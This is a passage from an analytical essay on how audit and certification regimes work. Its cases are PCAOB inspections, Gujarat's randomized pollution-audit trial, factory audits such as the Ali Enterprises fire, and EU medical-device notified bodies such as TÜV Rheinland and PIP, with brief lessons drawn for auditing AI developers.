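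The draft compared clients of inspected auditors with similar companies in the same countries whose auditors had no US-registered clients. None of the companies were themselves subject to US rules. The inspected auditors' clients produced more reliable accounts soon after the inspection, but their borrowing and investment did not detectably change. Borrowing and investment rose after the PCAOB published its inspection report, though the accounts did not improve further.

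Shroff acknowledged that lenders might simply have needed two years to notice that the accounts were better, but pointed out that earlier research had linked better accounts to more efficient investment after only one year. The effect on investment was also stronger for clients of auditors outside the Big Four. This is consistent with publication increasing trust, because a famous auditor's clients have less to gain from an inspector's approval.

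The published version, Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, asks a somewhat different question, and its figures should not be mixed with those in the draft:

| | 2015 draft | 2019 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The PCAOB publishes a report on the auditor | The auditor receives a report with no deficiencies |
| Financing | Long-term debt rises by 11.5%, from about 8.0% to 8.9% of assets | The company raises new external capital worth 1.4% of assets |
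| Investment | Rises by 10.9%, from about 4.6% to 5.1% of assets | Rises by 0.5% of assets |
| Where effects are larger | Companies short of finance; for investment, also clients of auditors outside the Big Four | Companies short of finance; countries where no local regulator inspects auditors |

For a company with $100 million in assets, the draft implies about $0.9 million more long-term debt, and the published version implies $1.4 million of new capital. Both imply about $0.5 million of extra investment. But the two versions study different events, so the draft suggests that investors valued knowing an inspection had taken place, while the published version ties the benefit to a good result.

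The published version also found that the effect on financing was stronger in countries with low corruption, strong rule of law and good regulation. Loan contracts may explain how this fits with the larger effects in countries without local inspections. After inspections, the contracts made more use of financial covenants, which let the lender step in if, for example, the borrower's profit falls below twice its interest payments. A covenant is of little use if the borrower can manipulate the profit figure or if local courts won't enforce the contract. Foreign inspectors can make manipulation harder by keeping the auditor honest, and so can replace a missing audit regulator, but the PCAOB can do nothing about courts that won't enforce contracts.

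Other studies disagree about how much people learn from the published reports. *The association between PCAOB inspection reports and seasoned equity offering discounting* found that companies had to sell new shares at a larger discount if they used a small auditor that the PCAOB had found deficient. But Hong and colleagues also describe a 2010 study by Lennox and Pittman, who concluded that audit clients learned very little from the reports. The public part omitted criticisms of firm-wide controls, gave no overall grade and did not disclose how many audits the inspectors had sampled. A 2014 study by Nagy found that firms lost significant market share when the PCAOB published criticisms they had failed to address. Readers seem to respond to inspection reports that contain information they can use.

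### How American investors responded

Gipper and colleagues studied the introduction of inspections inside the United States and found that investors' response to earnings news rose by almost 20%. They measured this response with the earnings response coefficient, which is the size of the price movement for a given earnings surprise across many announcements. The surprise is the difference between a company's annual earnings per share and the median analyst forecast. The price movement is measured relative to the market over the three days around the announcement. A 1% surprise moved the price by about 3.7% before inspections and about 4.4% afterwards.

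Investors' response to current earnings should change only when those earnings become more believable. This gives the measure a practical advantage over the share price itself, which could rise as soon as investors expect future audits to improve.

The PCAOB carried out limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003, began full inspections of all large firms in 2004, and phased in small firms over three years. For the large firms, Gipper and colleagues used foreign companies listed in the United States as the comparison group, because the PCAOB was not yet inspecting most of their auditors. The increase was weak after the limited inspections and clearer after the full ones.

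The main difficulty is that the law that created the PCAOB also changed much else. It required executives to certify their accounts and many companies to obtain an audit of their internal controls. Investors might also have trusted accounts more because companies had become careful after the scandals, particularly the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Gipper and colleagues tested these explanations in several ways:

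- The increase was even stronger among companies exempt from the audit of internal controls.
- It was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients.
- Changes in analysts' forecasts, or in what companies disclosed before announcing earnings, did not account for it.
- It also appeared among clients of small auditors, whose first inspections rarely coincided with the law's other requirements. Here the comparison group consisted of American companies whose auditors were still waiting for an inspection.

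The last test is the most convincing, although it rests on only 1,338 company-years. The strength of the results also depended somewhat on how the researchers handled extreme earnings surprises. New auditing standards and the threat of penalties arrived as part of the same regime as inspections, so the study supports public oversight as a whole but cannot isolate the effect of inspections.

Two of the three authors had ties to the PCAOB, where Gipper had been an economic research fellow and Leuz an economic advisor. The PCAOB did not fund the study, the data are public, and the authors offered to share their programs on request. The ties are not a strong reason to dismiss the result, especially as the studies of foreign firms found effects in the same direction.

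### Getting into China

China resisted inspections much longer than most countries. The PCAOB did not have full access to audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong until 2022. By the end of 2024, it had inspected firms in 58 foreign jurisdictions, including France, Germany and Switzerland.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 changed the incentives by requiring the SEC to ban trading in a company if a foreign government blocked inspections of its auditor for three years in a row. Congress has since shortened the period to two years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. In December 2021, the PCAOB (2021) formally determined that the Chinese authorities were blocking its inspections, which started the count toward a trading ban.

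Eight months later, the two sides signed an agreement. The PCAOB (2022) set three conditions for full access: it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, its inspectors would see complete working papers, and they could interview anyone involved. It then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to test the agreement at KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They reviewed eight audits of types that China had previously closed to inspection, including audits of large state-owned companies. The PCAOB reported that the authorities withheld nothing, and it withdrew its determination in December 2022. The inspectors found numerous potential deficiencies, about as many as in first inspections elsewhere.

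The timing suggests that threatening the companies' access to American investors persuaded the Chinese government to let inspectors see the auditors' work, after years of negotiation had failed. However, this is only one case, and the evidence comes from the PCAOB's account of its own success.

In November 2023, the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in settlements. In July 2025, it revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). The firm and its only partner also agreed to a $75,000 fine.

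It is now disputed whether inspectors have as much access in practice as they do on paper. In February 2026, the SEC's chair said that new PCAOB board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). That October, the PCAOB's chairman spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai (China Economic Review, 2026, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*).

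### Changes at the PCAOB

The studies of inspections mostly use data from before 2015, and the PCAOB has changed a good deal since then. Its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young and retired as an audit partner (Bramwell, 2026, *Logothetis 'Deeply Honored' to Be Chosen to Lead PCAOB*). His experience is useful, but it also raises the old worry that a regulator will become too close to the firms it inspects.

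Logothetis wants inspectors to make more use of audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), this could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits. It could also give firms some influence over what inspectors examine, whereas in China the PCAOB insisted on making that choice alone.

In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported. It adopted amendments to the quality-control standard in September. In August, it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

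In November 2026, the PCAOB moved to revoke the registrations of 97 audit firms, which *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) called the largest mass revocation in the board's history. This suggests stricter enforcement, but the number is weak evidence without data on how many of the firms were still auditing listed companies.

The PCAOB also approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still clear. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the plan will concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This may be a sensible use of limited staff, but auditors could often go unpunished for careless work until they audit a company whose accounts are badly wrong.

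## Pollution audits in Gujarat and factory audits in supply chains

American inspections put pressure on foreign auditors, but clients still chose and paid them. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat also changed who chose and paid the auditor, and it did so at randomly chosen plants, so it offers unusually good evidence on whether auditors' incentives affect what they report. Private audits of factories that supply global brands offer weaker evidence, but they cover many countries, including some where the state does little to protect workers.

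### Gujarat's old system

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered India's first third-party pollution audits, because government inspections were failing to keep plants within the legal limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

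The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. The regulator also punished polluters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that in the year before their trial the regulator had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off utilities at about 10%.

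In Gujarat, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. Many auditors probably skipped measurements, since plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800). Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them.

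Gujarat therefore had real penalties for plants and mostly theoretical ones for auditors, a combination that encourages plants to look for lenient auditors.

### The trial

Duflo and colleagues designed the trial with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that they judged eligible for a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were small or medium-sized textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, 233 plants moved to a reformed system and 240 stayed under the old one. The reform had four parts:

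- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck.
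- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In terms of the earlier incentive formula, the first two parts removed most of the future fees that an auditor stood to lose by reporting honestly, and the third made dishonest auditors more likely to be exposed.

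Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect it. This made it possible to compare what auditors reported with what a second team measured, under both systems:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
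| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The problem was clearest for suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of particulate readings as legal, but 59% of the repeat readings were over the limit. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit and the repeat readings did not, so the auditors must have been making up many of their figures. If plants had been cleaning up only as much as the law requires, the repeat readings would have clustered there too.

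False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the reform. For all pollutants together, the gap between the auditors' readings and repeat readings shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. The auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit, so the reform did not end false reporting.

The same figures give the chance that a passing reading was genuine, if we assume, generously, that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal. Under the old system, that chance was about 66% (56/85). A reader who knew the overall share of readings that were legal would have been 56% confident without any audit, so the audit added very little. Under the reformed system, the chance was about 92%. The difference is large, although these figures apply to single readings rather than whole plants, and pollution varies from day to day.

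Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the two systems and found that auditors reported readings within the legal limit 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system. The estimate that also adjusts for each plant's measured pollution is in the same direction but less certain. As with the Big Four in different countries, an audit firm's name was a poor guide to the quality of a particular audit.

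### The plants' response

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mainly because water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The estimated fall in air pollution was much smaller and could easily be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which overstates the evidence on air pollution.

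The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading of up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters, which were the ones that cleaned up, therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit.

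The Gujarat audits became more truthful because the auditors' incentives changed. Stricter punishment of polluters cannot explain the improvement, since both groups of plants faced the same regulator and the same penalties. But accurate reports probably reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to act on them.

Only about 70% of plants in each group submitted an audit in the first year, and the reform made no significant difference to that share in either year. Some of the other plants were disputing whether they had to submit one, had changed their products or had closed. But Duflo and colleagues suspected that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits, which would limit what honest auditors could achieve.

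### What the package cannot show

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. This matters because governments tend to adopt the cheap parts of a reform and drop the rest.

The parts of the reform probably depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never rechecked can keep the extra money without doing more careful work. If rechecks are the only change, plants can still hire auditors known for leniency. If the state assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work, the auditor still has a reason to invent the numbers. Central payment does not help much if plants can still choose their auditors.

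The trial provides weaker evidence on two parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell gradually during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed that season. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent recheck there, presumably because they realized they could be rechecked again.

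Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but they considered these figures far from definitive. The trial also lasted only two years, and with more time, auditors might have begun to collude with the people who rechecked their work.

Parts of the package would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had 42 private audit firms in the first year, all able to take the same measurements, so a plant lost little by getting one at random. Few organizations can examine a frontier model, and each would need time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues expected this problem in financial auditing and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. Repeat checks may be easier to copy, because a second team with the same access could rerun a random sample of an auditor's tests. These checks would be especially useful under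 the American state laws that leave developers to pay their own auditors.

### Whether the reform lasted

3ie, a nonprofit that supported the trial, reports that the regulator approved changes to the scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, with random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. According to J-PAL, software introduced that March assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed amount. The descriptions of the statewide scheme do not mention the accuracy bonus, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* called the changes "part of those tested".

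3ie thinks the reform succeeded politically because courts were monitoring industrial pollution, citizens were campaigning about it, and industry, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the old audits did not work. Few other places are likely to start with that much agreement.

Random assignment lasted for at least several years. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the regulator was still assigning auditors at random in April 2020. It is much less clear whether the audits remained accurate. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 review by India's national public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), covers the audit reports of 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Some of the audit data did not match the regulator's inspection reports or the readings from continuous monitors. Only six of the reports estimated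 the total quantity of pollution emitted, and five of those estimates were wrong. The regulator had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public could not see the reports.

This is weak evidence that the reform failed, because the 26 units included power stations, refineries and cement works, which are quite unlike the textile plants in the trial, and because a mismatch can have innocent causes. But nobody appears to have repeated the trial's comparison of audits with independent measurements, so it is unclear whether the 80% fall in false reports lasted.

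The regulator had also become stretched. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the operating permits it had granted under the main pollution laws rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while the samples it analyzed rose only from 19,567 to 24,542, so samples per permit fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. The state government abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018. If plants expected the regulator to do less in response to an honest report, the audits would have had less effect on pollution even with the assignment rules unchanged.

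India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students, explains that the rules of August 2025 also assign registered auditors at random. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, subject to written reasons and senior approval. The students worry that this veto makes private audits advisory. It lets the government overrule good audits as well as bad ones. The rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports, and without publication outsiders will find it hard to tell which kind was overruled.

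### Private audits of suppliers

Many global brands require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as working hours, pay and safety, and send private auditors to check. In these audits, a company or a certification scheme sets the standard, and the main penalty is usually the loss of orders.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, asked whether the violations an audit records depend on who carries it out. Short and colleagues analyzed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors recorded fewer violations when:

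- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer;
- someone from the team had audited that supplier before;
- the team had less training or less experience;
- everyone on the team was a man.

The result on payment fits the Gujarat trial. Training and experience probably affect how many problems an auditor finds. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, an earlier version of the study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2014) attributed the differences to how stringently auditors work.

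That seems likely, but it is harder to establish than in Gujarat because nobody assigned these auditors at random and no second team rechecked the factories for violations they had missed. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose buyers pay, and a factory may have fixed some problems before the same team came back. Like a low PCAOB deficiency rate, a low count of violations can come from lax checking as well as good conduct.

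The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Toffel, Short and Ouellet (2015), in *Codes in Context*, found that supplier factories followed the codes better in countries that had stringent labor laws and took an active part in the treaties of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards. An earlier version, *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes*, also found that codes work best in countries with a free press and active nongovernmental organizations.

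If auditors are also less thorough in countries with weak laws, the true gap between countries is larger than their reports suggest. Either way, these findings are mainly about the factories. They are weak evidence that audits are better in countries with strict labor law, because a factory there might treat its workers just as well without a private code. Readers still have some reason to be more confident in a factory that passes in such a country, because more of the factories there were probably sound to begin with.

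Journalists cannot fine anyone, but they can make a false certificate more likely to come to light, as can campaign groups and unions. This may partly make up for weak official enforcement, provided buyers care about the publicity.

### The Ali Enterprises fire

On September 11, 2012, a fire burned through the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 250, in Zaheer (2012), *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, to nearly 300, in Walsh and Greenhouse (2012), *Factory cleared for safety before deaths*. Many of the victims were behind locked exits. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard that covers health and safety, wages and working hours.

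At least four private organizations were involved in that certification. Social Accountability International owned the standard, and its sister body, Social Accountability Accreditation Services, oversaw the certifiers. RINA, an Italian company, issued the certificate on August 20. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labor rights group, says a RINA subcontractor carried out the audit. The accreditation body opened an investigation after the fire, according to a statement from the two Social Accountability bodies republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*.

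The factory had been audited before. KiK, a German retailer and the factory's main customer, wrote in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent third party had audited the factory four times, until it reported no more fire safety problems. The last audit was in December 2011. KiK said it had placed its orders in good faith.

The survivors' accounts suggest how a dangerous factory could pass so often. One worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. WSR Network, which promotes programs designed by workers, says workers were also forced to lie to auditors about their conditions. If these accounts are right, the factory knew when auditors were coming and prepared for them. Gujarat's auditors also scheduled their visits in advance, which is one reason the unannounced rechecks were valuable. An unannounced recheck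 of the Karachi factory ten days later might have found the extinguishers missing.

Staging does not excuse every oversight, however. The windows had bars, which are harder to hide for a day than a missing fire extinguisher. Workers earned less than the legal minimum wage and often worked 12-hour days. An auditor with access to accurate payroll records, or to workers who could speak safely, should have found at least some of this.

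The certificate may have made matters worse. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*, on the families' campaign for justice, includes the argument that neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to improve safety once the factory was certified as safe. This is plausible for KiK, which cited the certificate as a reason for its confidence. It is less convincing for the owners, who presumably knew about the locked exits, although the certificate did remove the risk of losing customers over them.

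State enforcement was also weak. The factory was not legally registered, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire* (2012). Its SA8000 certificate clearly had high credibility and very low quality, and no private layer of oversight revealed the gap before the fire. However, one disaster cannot show how often SA8000 certificates were wrong, and critics naturally remember this one.

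### Certificates where regulation is weak

Research on ISO 14001, the most widely adopted voluntary environmental standard, suggests that private audits can have value even without a strong state. To obtain the certificate, an organization must set up a system for managing its effects on the environment, but the certificate does not mean that its emissions are below any particular level.

*Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) compared certification with pollution in 159 countries from 1991 to 2005. More certificates were associated with lower emissions of sulfur dioxide, an air pollutant, in countries with less stringent environmental regulation, but not in countries with stringent regulation. The study found no association between certificates and water pollution under either kind of regulation, though it could examine water pollution in only 73 countries.

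Potoski and Prakash think that companies use certification strategically, cutting the pollution that outsiders can see and neglecting the rest. In Gujarat, by contrast, the improvement was in water pollution, which was the regulator's priority. Companies seem to cut the pollution that is watched by the people they need to satisfy.

The study supports a claim about air pollution in weakly regulated countries, not pollution in general. Because it uses national totals, it also cannot show that the certified companies themselves cut emissions. Countries where certification spread quickly may have been changing in other ways, such as exporting more to customers with environmental demands.

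In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analyzed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations, even though American environmental law is fairly strict. The two results can both be right, since a facility can comply better without emitting less sulfur dioxide. Certification may help companies obey strict laws and, where the laws are weak, push them to do more than the law requires.

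### Adding to the state or standing in for it

The labor and ISO studies mostly measure different things, though they appear to disagree about whether private assurance works better with a strong state or a weak one. Toffel and colleagues examined where factories behave best, while Potoski and Prakash estimated how much difference certification makes.

In an invented example, 90% of factories in a strict country are safe without certification and 92% with it, while in a lax country the figures are 50% and 65%. Certification can thus do much more good in the lax country even though a certified factory there is still much less likely to be safe. The 15-point improvement should matter most to a government or charity deciding where to promote audits, while a reader deciding whether to believe a certificate should compare 65% with 92%.

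Private audits complement state enforcement when officials use the results. Gujarat's regulator could not measure pollution at every plant, and the auditors could not impose penalties. With accurate audits, the regulator knew where to act, and the plants most likely to face penalties responded.

Private assurance can substitute for the state when someone else, usually a customer, can punish failure. *Public authority and private rules*, a study of why firms adopt ISO certificates, found that firms under heavy regulatory pressure are more likely to seek certification where regulatory institutions work well. But firms under pressure from international audiences were less likely to seek it in those places, which suggests that they want a certificate most when foreign customers cannot rely on the local regulator.

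A false certificate is also hardest to catch when local inspection is poor, because a foreign buyer who relies on the certificate for that reason has few other ways to check it. Substitution therefore seems most likely to work when the buyer can observe the result directly or pay for unannounced rechecks, and would move its orders elsewhere after a bad result. KiK was a large enough customer to threaten that, but no report it had seen since December 2011 gave it a reason to.

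## Choosing a certifier: medical devices and ships

Plants in Gujarat chose among auditors who answered to the plants' own regulator. Makers of medical devices in the European Union (EU) and shipowners can choose a certifier in another country, and the places where they sell or sail generally accept its certificate. The EU's AI Act relies on the same kind of certifier for some AI systems, so it matters how governments have dealt with customers who look for a lenient one.

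### One certificate for the whole market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration itself assesses whether a company may market a device. The EU gives this task to outside certifiers called notified bodies (Cohen, 2012, *Notified bodies*, BMJ). Each member state designates and supervises its own notified bodies. The maker of a high-risk device picks one, in any member state, and pays it. If the body approves the device, the maker can put the CE mark on it, and every other member state has to allow it on the market.

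This gives a government little reason to be strict with its own notified bodies. Suppose a country with 2% of the EU's patients hosts a lenient one. The country gets all the jobs and fees, but if the devices sell evenly across the EU, 98% of the injured patients live elsewhere.

In 2012, undercover reporters for the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested the European system by inventing a large metal-on-metal artificial hip, based on a device that had been recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. The investigation concluded that some of the bodies cared more about attracting business than about protecting patients (Medical Xpress, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation*, 2012). The search also led to an organization in a Seoul office block that was offering certification for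 the European market, according to *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012).

A certifier's sales pitch does not prove that it would have issued a certificate, and a sting like this cannot show how many real devices were approved after weak reviews. But when one approval gives a device access to the whole market, a few weak certifiers can do a lot of damage.

Even strict bodies give much less protection if makers can keep applying to new ones. If each of 14 bodies rejects 90% of unsafe devices, and their mistakes are independent, a maker that applies to all of them has a 77% chance of getting an unsafe device past at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁴). In the earlier illustration, a reader starts out 70% confident that a product is safe. A pass on a single attempt should raise that to about 96%, but a pass after up to 14 attempts should raise it only to about 75%. Real bodies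 would tend to make the same mistakes, so repeated attempts would help makers less than this, but a reader still needs to know how many bodies rejected the device.

### What TÜV Rheinland missed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body in 1997. TÜV was a large, well-known firm, and the court judgments do not suggest that PIP chose it for leniency. The case is better evidence of how little a respectable certifier had to check, and of what happened when patients tried to hold it responsible.

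TÜV approved PIP's quality system and the implants' design file, then returned for periodic audits. Its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses. It checked PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

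From late 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheap, unauthorized gel instead of the approved one from Nusil. TÜV announced its visits, and before each one PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid evidence of the unauthorized one. Workers at the Karachi factory described a similar practice, saying it put out fire extinguishers for its auditors. Inspectors from the French health products agency discovered PIP's fraud in March 2010, after the company had sold nearly a million implants worldwide. The fraud had an estimated 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 women with PIP implants in France later had them removed.

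PIP deleted purchases of the unauthorized gel from its computer records but did not falsify its records of Nusil purchases. Those records showed that it bought no Nusil gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, accepted the lower court's finding that the lack of Nusil purchases was an obvious anomaly. An unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, and so would asking the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

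TÜV argued that auditors could not have found the mismatch just by noticing low orders. They would have had to separate this gel from PIP's many other materials, count the right type of implant and allow for existing stocks, which made sense only if they already suspected something. TÜV also argued that the implants had ruptured at an average rate until 2009. These arguments would be stronger if PIP's purchases had been somewhat low, but the company was buying none of its main ingredient. It is hard to excuse auditors who examined purchasing and did not ask why.

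### The same audits in French and German courts

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017). The German judges asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a maker's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there were signs that a device might not comply. The court held that notified bodies act to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim damages.

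Under this rule, certain indications oblige an auditor to read the business records, but the auditor may need to read the records to find those indications. A certifier worried about liability might prefer not to read them.

Schmitt lost in June 2017. In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, relied on the lower court's finding that TÜV had no reason for suspicion before December 2008. Schmitt argued that silicone implants were dangerous and the gel easy to swap, but the judges held that this general risk was not an indication of fraud. They also declined to consider what a French regulator's report might have shown about the need to watch PIP closely, because Schmitt had not relied on its contents in the lower courts.

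The French courts had the results of a criminal investigation, including the figures on gel purchases. French and German judges therefore applied the same EU ruling to the same certifier but with different evidence. Some of the apparent difference in strictness between the two countries is probably due to what the claimants managed to prove.

German law did not rule out such claims altogether. In a later case, a health insurer sought €50,287 from TÜV for operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that the patients could not rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV. But it also held that a notified body could in principle owe patients damages for wrongdoing, because the rules on certification exist partly to protect them. It sent the case back to the court in Nuremberg.

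None of this led to compensation from TÜV in Germany. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP-Brustimplantate* (2023) reports that the last pending German claim had failed by November 2023, after more than 240 dismissals. It also reports that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had rejected claims. TÜV cites the 2017 judgment in its support but does not mention the 2020 judgment.

French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, even though PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. TÜV had to pay €5.8 million in provisional compensation to about 1,700 women. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, and the women were told to pay the money back, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. In 2018, the Cour de cassation overturned that decision and sent the case to Paris,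 according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

Meanwhile, thousands of other women had sued. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), upheld TÜV's liability and accepted claims from 13,456 women. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not establish that they had the certified model. The Paris court limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006, which excluded several hundred claimants, and a court in Versailles rejected claims from more than 200 women living in Sweden.

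The Cour de cassation tried to resolve this in May 2023. It made the finding of fault against TÜV final. But it quashed the part of the Aix judgment that covered implants going back to April 2001, because the fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. It also quashed the Paris time limit and the Versailles judgment. The remaining disputes went to the appeal court in Lyon, whose decisions TÜV could appeal again.

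So what TÜV owed for the same audits depended heavily on where patients sued. The Aix court ordered it to pay each claimant €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). For 13,456 women, that comes to about €40 million, less than 2% of the TÜV group's annual revenue of roughly €2.3 billion. The final bill could be much larger. In a 2023 ruling for 13 women, the same court awarded an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 received that much, the total would be about €223 million, though the 13 may not be typical.

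Even the larger figure is weak evidence that lawsuits keep certifiers careful. To be deterred, an auditor visiting PIP in 2004 would have had to worry about a judgment that became final 19 years later, in one of several countries. Fines or a lost designation can come sooner, but only if someone checks the notified bodies.

### Stricter certifiers and longer queues

After the PIP scandal, the EU stopped leaving each government to inspect its notified bodies alone. From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined the home authority's inspections. This deals with the problem of a small country with a lenient certifier, because the inspectors now include officials from other countries whose patients are at risk.

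The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from roughly 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2018. Some lost their designation or had it narrowed, while others gave it up or merged. The fall suggests the inspections were serious, but it does not show how many of the bodies that left had been doing poor work.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 went further and made every notified body qualify again. It also closed some of the gaps that PIP and the fake hip had exposed:

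- Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, whether or not they suspect anything.
- A maker cannot apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment.
- A maker must disclose earlier applications that another body refused or that it withdrew before a decision.

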